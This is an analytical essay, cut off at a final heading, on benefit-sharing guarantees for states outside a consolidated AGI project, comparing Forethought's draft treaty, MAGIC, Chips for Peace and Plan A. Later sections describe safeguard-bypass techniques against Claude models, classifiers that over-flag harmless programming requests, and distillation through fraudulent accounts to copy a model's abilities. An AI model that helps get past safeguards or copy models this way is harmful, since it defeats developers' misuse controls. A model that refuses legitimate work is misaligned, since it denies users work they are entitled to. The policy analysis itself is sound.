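# Benefit-sharing guarantees for states left out of a consolidated AI project

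## The bargain between an AI project and the states outside it

A benefit-sharing guarantee is a binding promise, made in advance, to give states outside a dominant AI project access to its technology, money or other gains for as long as they meet stated conditions. The idea is part of proposals to move the most advanced AI development from competing companies into a consolidated project, meaning a single national or multinational programme that has a monopoly either by law or because nobody else can keep up. Most countries would not be members. An excluded state is one that is outside the project and has no effective say in its decisions.

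In the simplest form of the exchange, excluded states agree not to train rival AI systems at the most advanced level, steal the project's technology or sabotage its work. In return, the project agrees to share its gains by letting these states use its systems (access sharing), paying them part of its income (proceeds sharing), or both. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out a detailed version. Under its draft treaty, a non-member is "in good standing" if it has verifiably stayed below a limit on training and has not attacked member countries. A country that loses this status loses the benefits, and members stop all AI-related trade with it. The note is a work in progress, and its author is sure that many of the specifics are wrong.

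An excluded state gives up its own programme at the start but would receive most of the gains only after the project has succeeded. By then, the project may need the state's restraint much less.

### The technical terms

Developers train a modern AI model by having a computer adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on the data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by removing its safeguards. The bargain should therefore cover theft of the weights as well as rival training, because a thief gets the trained model without paying for the training.

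A frontier training run trains a model at least as capable as any yet built. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained, so proposals usually identify these runs by how much computation they use, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Forethought's draft sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP and lets the project change the figure as better methods produce the same ability from less computation.

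Hosted access means using a model that stays on its owner's computers. The user sends requests over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The owner can limit or end the service, so a state with hosted access depends on the owner's continued goodwill, unlike a state that holds the weights. Forethought offers countries in good standing cheap, restricted API access.

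Many of the proposals aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term without a settled definition. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), defines it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Forethought's definition is stricter, requiring a system to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The definition matters to an excluded state because it affects how large the gains would be when the project reaches its goal and how long the state might wait for them.

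### The case for one project and the case against it

Supporters of consolidation worry about racing, which means developing AI faster or less safely for fear that a rival will get there first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race between powerful nations would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and worsen the prospects of technical safety research. It recommends international cooperation in general, not a monopoly, but a developer without close competitors has more freedom to stop. Forethought values a monopoly largely for that reason, and judges that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable once AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The main objection is that a monopoly would concentrate power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which considers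 a global project as one condition for relaxing a treaty that restricts AI, lists as a downside that the project could become powerful relative to any single signatory. A related essay, *thoughts on agi and world government*, raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), other states may worry that a country with a national project would use its AI against their security and sovereignty, and may respond by racing or threatening conflict. Forethought wants outsiders to benefit partly because this is fairer and partly to discourage them from theft, espionage and racing.

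### Three kinds of excluded state

An American-led project would leave out states in very different positions. China is the clearest example of a rival with its own frontier programme. As of January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted the United States and China as the main frontier states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them. Forethought does not propose China as a founding member because it presumes Washington would refuse. Its draft does invite China to join later, and keeps Taiwan off the founding list to make that more likely.

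A rival that accepts the bargain gives up a real chance of reaching AGI first, or at least of staying close behind. A share of revenue alone is unlikely to persuade a government that expects coercion from whoever controls the technology. The promise must also reassure it about its security, which is presumably why Forethought adds a commitment not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Dennis and colleagues think that a dominant United States might offer competitors restricted and conditional benefits for this purpose, though they expect greater political and security difficulties than with other recipients. The form of the benefit also matters, because in models of competition they cite, shared technology narrows the gap and so encourages a lagging state to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

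American policy in late 2026 left little room for such an offer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report of 20 November in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that sees its lead as a defence has an obvious reason not to share what sustains it.

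Some states have no frontier programme but could start one, or control something the project needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips. Forethought says such states could threaten to withhold equipment from the United States, supply China instead, or pool their resources in an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker. It considers these threats unlikely today but expects them to become more plausible if governments come to believe that AGI is near.

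States that supply key inputs to AI can bargain for more than a promised share of the benefits. Forethought's plan would make the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founding members, with votes as well as benefits, because of their place in the chip supply chain. A guarantee offered to them as outsiders would have to compete with membership. Taiwan would be in the strangest position, because it would start outside the founding group despite holding perhaps the most important input of all.

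The terms such a state can get depend on its outside option, meaning what it could expect if it refused the bargain and acted alone. Europe has begun to develop one. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched a joint non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). It starts with more than €1 billion, including €800 million that private partners have committed over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) each year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running day and night. The laboratory aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers and is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector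 on AI frontier research lab*.

The laboratory's opening budget is modest. Forethought projects from current trends that the largest single training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, several hundred times as much. The Élysée presents the laboratory as a search for approaches beyond today's large language models, so its importance may not depend only on its size, but for now it improves its founders' bargaining position only a little.

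Most states have neither a frontier programme nor a critical input. They would give up almost nothing by pledging to stay below 10^27 FLOP, because they could not reach that level anyway. The project might still want control over what happens on their territory. Four days before Bessent's remarks, for example, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. The project might also want diplomatic support, which Dennis and colleagues expect frontier states to seek in exchange for benefits. Fairness is another argument for sharing benefits. Forethought admits that its list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, and its only defence is that this may be the only feasible way to put some international check on AGI.

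These states could gain a lot relative to what they give up, but they have the least means of enforcing the promise. Dennis and colleagues point out that a frontier state could withdraw promised benefits after recipients had planned around them, leaving those recipients more vulnerable and dependent than before.

### How a guarantee differs from aid, sales and policy

Governments and companies already spread some of AI's benefits abroad without guaranteeing anything. Aid is the most familiar channel. Dennis and colleagues mention the US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. The donor chooses the sum and can let the programme lapse. Companies also choose where to sell their AI services. In January 2025, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Syria or Venezuela. That list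 includes several states whose restraint an American-led project would most want.

Export policy is more formal but just as easy to change. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. The American government can tighten or loosen that limit at any time, and owes China nothing if it does. A guarantee sets the terms in advance and gives a state that has met the conditions a claim to the benefits.

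If a consolidated project stopped all frontier training elsewhere, a country that lost access to its models could not turn to a competitor for an equally capable one. In a shorter article on the same report, Clare, Manning and Dennis acknowledge that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI widely by themselves. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of access to advanced models is falling fast. But today's market has many sellers, so cheap access now is weak evidence about access under such a project.

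### Origins and present status

The exchange of restraint for benefits is older than AI research on the subject. The American Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 offered other countries civilian nuclear technology, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and kept a right to peaceful nuclear energy. Researchers began applying the idea to AI in 2020 with the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinary profit, and a plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) came in 2023. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) used the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network as its model, on the grounds that the main uses of AGI would probably be commercial rather than military or scientific. The draft treaty followed in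 January 2026.

No government had adopted a consolidated project by December 2026, and none had given excluded states a guarantee of the kind these proposals describe. The European laboratory comes closest in form, but it will work alongside existing companies and has no monopoly. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reported in July that twenty-nine countries had signed a treaty to create an intergovernmental body for cooperation on AI, a much looser arrangement than a single developer.

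American initiatives include parts of the bargain but don't combine them. In November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes as a framework for protecting supply chains for AI (now called "super intelligence" by the Trump administration). The signatories agreed to cooperate against theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. China's foreign ministry responded by objecting to closed, exclusive groupings. On benefits, seventeen countries including the United States endorsed an initiative in October to widen researchers' access to advanced computing, as IANS reported in *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), but this was a statement of aims and created no entitlement.

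Any American-led project would also need a change of attitude in Washington. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (A News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Forethought argues for working out the details now because some event might shift political opinion suddenly, and leaders would then act quickly on whatever plans were available.

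The case for adopting such a plan depends heavily on whether a guaranteed share would change what excluded states do, given what each could gain by racing, stealing or holding out for more. It also depends on whether the project would keep its promise once it had the capability and no longer needed their restraint. Nobody has yet been able to observe either.

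## The terms that existing proposals set

The most detailed offer to excluded states is the draft treaty that Forethought published in January 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote it as an appendix to his note on an international AGI project, and named the proposed organisation "Intelsat for AGI" after the satellite body he modelled it on. He doesn't currently plan to continue this research. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about such a project since he first wrote the note. Two changes in his views weaken the argument for a monopoly. He now thinks it more likely that any burst of software progress driven by AI systems themselves would be fairly muted, and more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their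 developers intend.

The draft's wording is still worth reading closely, because the other proposals mostly give only general principles. It also differs in places from MacAskill's own summary, and some of the differences would matter a great deal to a country outside the project.

### Who would be in and who would be out

Nine countries would found the organisation. Five (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The chip industry depends on the other four, which are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Any other economy, and any company worth more than $1 trillion, could apply to join by buying equity. Forethought names China, the European Union and Taiwan among those it would invite. Taiwan would invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, and might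 get discounted shares in exchange for providing chip factories.

A country could therefore be outside because it refused to join, because it couldn't afford to, or because the members turned it away. Members can reject an applicant by a two-thirds vote, even if it is willing to pay and obey the rules. Cost would probably keep out many more countries. Only countries that provide more than 1% of the investment get a seat on the board of governors. MacAskill expects a single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised only that much, a seat would cost over $10 billion, more than many governments spend in a year.

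Members may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP only if the organisation approves and can verify that the training doesn't give the model a meaningful ability to automate AI research. MacAskill summarises this as a ban on all frontier training outside the project, but the treaty text is looser, and a member's companies could apparently still get permission to train very large models for other purposes. In return, members receive profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions, and the right to buy frontier chips (Nvidia's H100 "or better").

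Non-members get no such right, even if they meet every condition. In November 2026 China could already buy the H200, a newer chip than the H100, under licence, so the draft, read strictly, could leave a compliant non-member with worse hardware access than China had before any treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also treats advanced chips as a key incentive for governments to take part in the institutions it proposes. Chips are a more powerful reward than hosted access because their owner can train models on them, which is presumably why MacAskill keeps them for members.

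### Good standing and what it buys

Forethought's two conditions for good standing are verifiable restraint in training and no cyber attacks or "other aggressive action" against members.

Both conditions look simple, but a government deciding whether to accept them would find several gaps:

- The training condition applies to countries that have not "themselves" tried to cross the limit. It's unclear whether a government would answer for a private company on its territory, or for one of its companies renting computers abroad.
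- There is no starting date. Read literally, a country that crossed the limit before the treaty existed could never qualify, and a country that lost its status would have no procedure for regaining it. This matters most for rivals with frontier programmes of their own.
- Members accept oversight of their training, but the draft creates no inspections for non-members. A country would have to prove that it had not done something, without knowing what evidence would be enough.
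- "Aggressive action" has no definition. A cyber attack to steal model weights would clearly count, but paying an employee to copy them might not.

A country that meets the conditions would receive four benefits, including a fraction of the project's profits. MacAskill's summary calls this a share of equity, which is a stronger promise because equity normally gives its holder a lasting claim and sometimes a vote.

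The country could also buy API access to whichever models the organisation chose to open up, and trade for new products developed by AI. The summary describes the access as cheap, but the treaty sets no price, so this benefit is little more than permission to buy.

The project would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people on that country's soil. This is probably the most valuable promise for a state that fears coercion. But the draft lists it among the benefits that a country forfeits when it loses its good standing. Read literally, the draft would withdraw this promise from a country that had trained one oversized model. MacAskill may not intend this, since the promise refers to "any country", but a rival government would surely notice it.

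The last benefit is "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". The draft doesn't define the resources, say what share would be fair, or name anyone to settle a disagreement about it.

A country without good standing would lose all of this and face the ban on AI-related trade. MacAskill also wants supplier countries outside the project to commit not to sell to such countries, and names China and Russia as potential targets. The severity of the penalty depends on what counts as AI-related. It would be mild while the project was still struggling, but once the project had built AGI in MacAskill's demanding sense, nearly every product could involve some AI in its production, and the ban would come close to a general embargo.

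The arrangement is also temporary, and permanent terms would replace it within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A country that gave up its own programme, relying on these benefits, would have them in writing only until the project developed AGI, or shortly afterwards.

### The voting arithmetic

Votes in Forethought's proposed organisation would follow equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders would share 15%, and 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing. Countries and companies that join later could buy the remaining 23% in stages, though companies would get no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as whether a non-member is in good standing, how to enforce the agreement, and whether to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds.

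If every share carried a vote, the United States (52%) and the eight smaller founders (15%) would together hold 67%, just above the 66.67% threshold for major decisions. The smaller founders would hold just under 1.9 points each on average, so if one of average size dissented, the total would drop to about 65.1% and the United States would have to find the missing votes elsewhere. Nobody could pass anything against the United States, because everyone else together would hold 48%. Countries outside the founding group could hold at most 33%, slightly less than the third needed to block a major decision, so a united founding group could take away a country's good standing even if every other government voted against it.

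It's unclear whether every share would carry a vote. Votes are proportional to equity, which suggests that the 10% reserve carries them, but the draft lists influence over decisions as something members receive on top of what non-members get, which suggests that it doesn't. Shares from the reserve wouldn't earn a country a board seat, because seats go to countries that have invested more than 1%, and countries in good standing receive their shares without investing. Members might also claim part of the reserve, because the draft gives them every benefit that non-members have.

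The answer changes who controls the decision on good standing. The figures below assume that shares without a vote drop out of the total.

| Who votes besides the founders | Shares that vote | US share of votes | All founders' share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in good standing (10%) and later member countries (23%) | 100% | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Later member countries only (23%) | 90% | 57.8% | 74.4% |
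| Countries in good standing only (10%) | 77% | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Nobody | 67% | 77.6% | 100% |

In the bottom two rows, the United States alone has a two-thirds majority. Those rows apply early in the project, before any other country has bought shares, and also later if companies have bought the whole 23%. Later member countries would have to buy just over 1% of the equity to bring the United States below two-thirds of the votes if the reserve carries votes, or just over 11% if it doesn't.

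MacAskill's summary guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. The treaty text leaves this rule out, so a non-member would need to convince Washington, rather than a group of countries, that it has behaved.

The draft also doesn't specify what happens when neither side reaches two-thirds. If a country has good standing until members vote to remove it, the United States could protect a friendly state alone, since its 52% is enough to block a decision. If members must vote to grant good standing, the United States could withhold it from a country that had met both conditions.

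### Proposals that reward only those who sign

Other plans for controlling frontier AI give nothing to countries that stay out. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single secure facility that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory countries would require cloud-computing providers to block all other training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's draft. Hausenloy et al. based this threshold on the frontier models of 2023 and expected to lower it as developers learned to get more ability out of less computation. Signatories would impose export controls on AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment for countries that refused to sign and for signatories that broke the rules.

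Under the MAGIC proposal, signatories would share the benefits "equitably". The paper anticipates that MAGIC's earliest products would be scientific results, such as medical advances, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. Profits would come later, if MAGIC built general systems safe enough to deploy. The paper has no formula for dividing the profits and no voting rule.

Membership would be open to every country, and the MAGIC paper calls for early, credible commitments to keep it open. But it also suggests that security might require much narrower participation in the research itself, and it expects countries to join for the economic benefits and greater safety even without access to MAGIC's internal work. A small country could sign the treaty, enforce the ban at home, and still have no effective say over the project. It would legally be a member, but in practice its position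 would be much like that of a non-member in good standing under Forethought's draft.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) also reserves the benefits for members, but without a consolidated project. Companies would continue to develop frontier AI under national safety rules that members agreed on jointly. Members would also share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer members that would otherwise gain little, and coordinate export controls so that non-members couldn't undercut the agreement. Benefit sharing is meant partly to compensate countries for accepting regulation and non-proliferation, and partly to make the package legitimate.

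O'Keefe is more concerned than MacAskill with what recipients want. He argues that they should lead in describing what would attract them and help shape the agreement from the beginning. They could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting models to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training for their own experts, and cash. Under Forethought's plan, by contrast, a small group of rich democracies would settle the terms with the United States and then invite everyone else. O'Keefe favours generous terms partly because China may offer developing countries technology with fewer conditions.

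O'Keefe acknowledges a tension in this offer. If members share chips or model weights, a recipient could leave the agreement and keep them. He concludes that benefits must be useful to the recipient and still hold up if the recipient defects, but he doesn't claim to know how to design such benefits.

The exclusion works only as long as members control the supply of chips. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. He also warned that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the agreement unless China joined. The same problem would affect MAGIC's export controls and Forethought's trade penalty.

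O'Keefe thinks his framework works best when private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith, because governments may find it harder to police their own systems. A state-run consolidated project is the case he worries about, so his terms would need substantive changes to fit one.

### Paying with benefits or with power

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) starts from the idea that what a country receives should depend on what the project wants from it, and asks what the American government could get in return for sharing AI's benefits. He also supports sharing for reasons of fairness, but concentrates on two strategic uses.

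One aim is to persuade countries to join a coalition that develops AI safely, as in O'Keefe's plan. The other is to protect an American lead, so that a US-led effort has time to slow down, test its systems and do more safety research. To serve the second aim, a competitor might receive specialised AI models that are useful mainly for defence, in exchange for a credible commitment to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal model weights. An ally with a critical input, such as Taiwan, might receive military protection and money in exchange for securing the supply of that input and supporting stricter export controls.

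Justen distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly as it was, from power sharing, which changes it. Examples of power sharing include giving the receiver the weights of the most advanced models, offensive military technology, or a veto on important decisions about AI. He admits that the boundary is blurry, because a very large, irrevocable payment also makes the receiver more powerful.

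Justen doubts that benefits would be enough for the United States to persuade a country to give up something as important as its own advanced AI programme. China could worry that the United States would break the agreement, keep control of the technology, and leave China with little in return. He suggests that in a tense period, China might even see an attack on American data centres as in its interest.

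By this standard, Forethought's draft offers non-members benefits and assurances but no power. Even if the 10% reserve carried full votes, it couldn't block anything. Membership wouldn't give China a veto either. Even if China bought the entire 23% available to later members and every country in good standing voted with it, they would have 33% of the votes, just short of what they would need to block a major decision. If Justen is right about what a rival would demand, the draft suits countries without a serious AI programme better than it suits China, whose restraint matters most.

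Justen's list of possible benefits is much longer than MacAskill's. It includes disaster insurance, electricity grids, counter-terrorism support and regular briefings on American AI development. It also includes resources in space, such as solar energy and helium-3 from the Moon, if AI progress is very fast. These might be examples of "newly-valuable resources", although he says such offers belong to futures that would seem like science fiction today.

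### Letting other countries catch up

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the monopoly that makes compensation necessary. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action called Plan A, presented as a scenario. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, and delay its arrival until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The group puts the probability of something like this happening at only 5–20%, according to an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

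Forethought wants one developer to be far enough ahead that it can pause without losing its lead. Under Plan A, governments can pause because they can see one another's research and computing, and because the United States and China raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible, and that openness combined with a slower pace would let other companies and countries catch up naturally. Countries would still give up the freedom to exceed the ceiling, but they would not be asked to stay permanently behind a leader.

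Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes what Plan A offers other countries once Washington and Beijing have made their deal. These countries become observers with almost no vote. They agree to follow the rules, and receive data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth that AI creates. Alexander gives no amount for that share and describes no way for an observer to claim it if the two large powers changed their minds. He considers the offer unnecessary, because he thinks no other country can do much with AI, and calls it "a nice gesture", though these are his opinions and not the group's.

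Kokotajlo describes a wider deal that would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. The two accounts do not make clear whether the Netherlands, for instance, would help make the rules or only observe.

This uncertainty is serious because such countries could refuse. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over security guarantees, access to technology and exemptions. He is probably right. MacAskill would make three of the five founding members because of that leverage, so it's hard to see why they would accept observer status in a deal between two other powers.

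Hosting the promised data centres also carries a risk. Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the United States and China can each destroy the other's AI computing capacity if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo wants the data centres built after the deal to be the ones destroyed, so that nobody can restart the race with far more computing power than before. These would presumably include any new data centre in an observer country, which could then lose its most visible benefit because of a dispute it had no part in.

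### Who judges compliance

The same benefits can be worth very different amounts depending on who decides whether a country has earned them. Justen's row in this comparison lists options because he doesn't propose a particular agreement.

| Proposal | Who is excluded | What is on offer | Condition | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | Countries that don't join, can't afford to, or lose the vote on admission | Profit share, paid access to selected models, respect for sovereignty, a share of newly valuable resources | No unapproved training above 10^27 FLOP and no attacks on members | Members, by two-thirds of weighted votes |
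| Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC | Countries that don't sign | Nothing for non-signatories; scientific results and later profits for signatories | Sign and enforce the ban on other advanced AI development | Signatories verify one another |
| O'Keefe: Chips for Peace | Countries that don't accept the three commitments | Nothing for non-members; model access, computing, training or cash for members | Safety regulation, benefit sharing and non-proliferation | International inspectors, other members and powerful states |
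| Justen: strategic sharing | Rivals and allies outside a US-led effort | Money, AI access, security support, limited consultation | Stop risky development, don't steal weights, or secure key supplies | Undecided; an international body or mutual review |
| AI Futures Project: Plan A | Observer countries with almost no vote | Data centres, access to AI systems, a share of AI wealth | Follow the rules of the US–China deal | Each country regulates its own companies; nations settle disputes according to their bargaining power |

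O'Keefe gives the fullest account of how compliance would be judged. An intergovernmental organisation would publish safety standards and send experts to check that members applied them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear facilities. Members would also assess one another, as they do under the Financial Action Task Force's standards against money laundering. Influential members, such as the United States, would add their own intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy. A country that failed to apply the standards could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe doesn't specify who would vote on an expulsion, but separating the inspectors from the governments that benefit would at least give an accused country some evidence to argue with. Forethought's draft provides for no inspectors, hearing or appeal in decisions on good standing.

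Plan A leaves even more to negotiation. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, quotes the scenario as prohibiting a training practice if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", agree that it is unsafe. The critic objects that agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight about, whereas this one gives them better information and lets the stronger side win. The critic also doubts that democracies other than the United States would have much influence, because China would refuse a system in which they could outvote it. Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to impose. He argued that open research with case-by-case bargaining would still be a significant improvement on the present, and invited better designs. His answer is reasonable for the two countries that can threaten each other's data centres, but a country without bargaining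 clout would have only their goodwill to protect it.

Most of these arrangements check only whether the recipient has kept its promises. Only Justen suggests that the parties could also oversee the provider and verify that it had delivered the benefits. Forethought's draft has a procedure for deciding whether a non-member has broken the rules, but none for deciding whether the project has underpaid it.

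## Sharing use of the models

A government would find it harder to verify promised access to an AI model than promised payments, because the model's owner can slow the service, allow fewer requests or answer with a weaker model without formally withdrawing anything. Anthropic, an American developer, already sends requests to an older model when the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model block them, and it notifies the user, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A country that depended on promised access would have to trust such notices or keep testing the service itself.

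The form of access also matters because it affects how much control the recipient has. The table lists the forms from least control to most. Dennis and colleagues discuss applications, APIs and published weights. Hosting a model inside the recipient's country is a compromise between an API and a transfer of the weights.

| Form of access | What the recipient can do | What it costs | Who can end it | What misuse it allows |
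|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished application | Use the functions that the maker chose | Nothing, or a subscription | The maker | Mostly misuse of those functions |
| Hosted access through an API | Build its own services on the model, within the owner's rules | A fee for each request | The owner, or the owner's government | Harmful requests that get past the safeguards, and copying of the model's abilities |
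| Hosted access on local computers | The same, while keeping its data in the country | Fees and a share of the cost of a data centre | The owner or its government, and also the host government | The same, and theft of the weights |
| Possession of the weights | Run, copy and alter the model | Often nothing for the weights, but computers, power and engineers to run them | Nobody | Anything the model can do once someone removes its safeguards |

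Finished applications are the easiest to use. A clinic with software for reading X-rays needs no programmers, and the software has few harmful uses. General chatbots such as ChatGPT are also applications, but they have so many uses that their makers must rely on safeguards to prevent misuse. Dennis and colleagues consider applications aimed at the United Nations' development goals promising and low-risk, and suggest that donors could fund them immediately.

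With an API, a country's own programmers can build what they think it needs, such as a tutoring service in a local language. The model's owner usually charges by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Some owners offer free allowances, but these can be small. In January 2025 Google limited free use of its Gemini 1.5 Pro API to 50 requests a day, enough for a student's experiment but not for a school system. Under Forethought's draft treaty, non-members could buy API access.

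Moving the computers into the recipient's territory lets data stay in the country and makes it awkward for the owner to take the machines back. But if the owner encrypts the weights and keeps the keys, it can still stop the model remotely. The owner's government also keeps some power over the data. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, warned in January 2026 that American law binds cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so American authorities can demand data that these companies store in Britain. The host government could seize the building and try to extract the weights, so an owner would probably offer local hosting only to countries it trusted.

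A state that holds the weights can keep its requests private, train the model further on its own data, and continue using it after a dispute with the developer. But the model won't improve unless the state can improve it or the developer supplies new versions. Holding the weights is part of India's policy. Dennis and colleagues report that its IndiaAI programme builds local applications on open-source models.

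### Why durable access is also the riskiest

An owner that can cut off users can also stop them from misusing the model. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around these checks. When researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to every user. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. If Anthropic had handed out the weights, it could not have fixed other people's copies this way.

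This protection takes away some of the recipient's privacy and independence. A foreign ministry that uses such a model has to let an American company store its requests and accept that the company will sometimes refuse legitimate work. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless programming requests more often than the old one did. Local hosting makes the conflict worse, because a government that wants the computers on its own territory to keep its data secret won't want the owner to monitor them. Without monitoring, the owner loses much of its ability to detect misuse.

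So a cautious project would be least willing to give the kind of access that recipients would value most as insurance. O'Keefe left this problem unsolved, but there are two partial ways around it. One is for the project to share results instead of models. Once it has published the design of a vaccine or a hardier variety of wheat, it can't take the knowledge back, and most of that knowledge is of little use as a weapon. But the project would then choose which problems to solve.

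The project could also release the weights of older models. Releasing them would add little danger if models of similar ability were already in circulation, though recipients would always be at least a generation behind. But age alone doesn't make a model safe. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Publishing its weights after two years would be reasonable only if defenders had by then fixed the flaws it can find.

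### Copying a model through its answers

A recipient with only hosted access can capture some of a model's ability through distillation. It sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This doesn't reveal the original weights, but it saves the recipient much of the expensive trial and error needed to get good answers. The recipient needs a fairly capable model to start with, as well as computers and skilled staff, so distillation helps a country with a serious AI industry far more than one without.

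American companies have accused Chinese competitors of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model had just drawn worldwide attention, but it did not publish the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China at the time, so excluding a country had not been enough to keep determined users out.

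Anthropic's figures are the most detailed public ones, but outsiders can't check the account records behind them, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. The figures also count questions rather than results, so they don't show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude and how much from the companies' own considerable research.

A country could get around a treaty limit on the size of training runs by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This can take far less computation than training at the frontier, so the country could copy the project's best model while staying below Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP. It would still meet the training condition for good standing, and the ban on "aggressive action" is undefined and might not cover the copying. The project could forbid distillation in its terms of service, but it would still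 have to detect it.

Capping the number of requests wouldn't work well. A country with five million pupils each asking four questions a day would send 20 million requests daily, more than Anthropic attributed to all three companies together. A cap low enough to prevent copying on that scale would make the service useless to a school system. The project would instead need to look for suspicious patterns in the requests, which means reading more of what recipients ask. It could also hide the model's intermediate reasoning or withhold its newest models from countries it distrusted, but either would make the benefit less valuable. One weakness of the imitator is that it needs continued access to better models to keep catching up this way.

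### Electricity, skills and money

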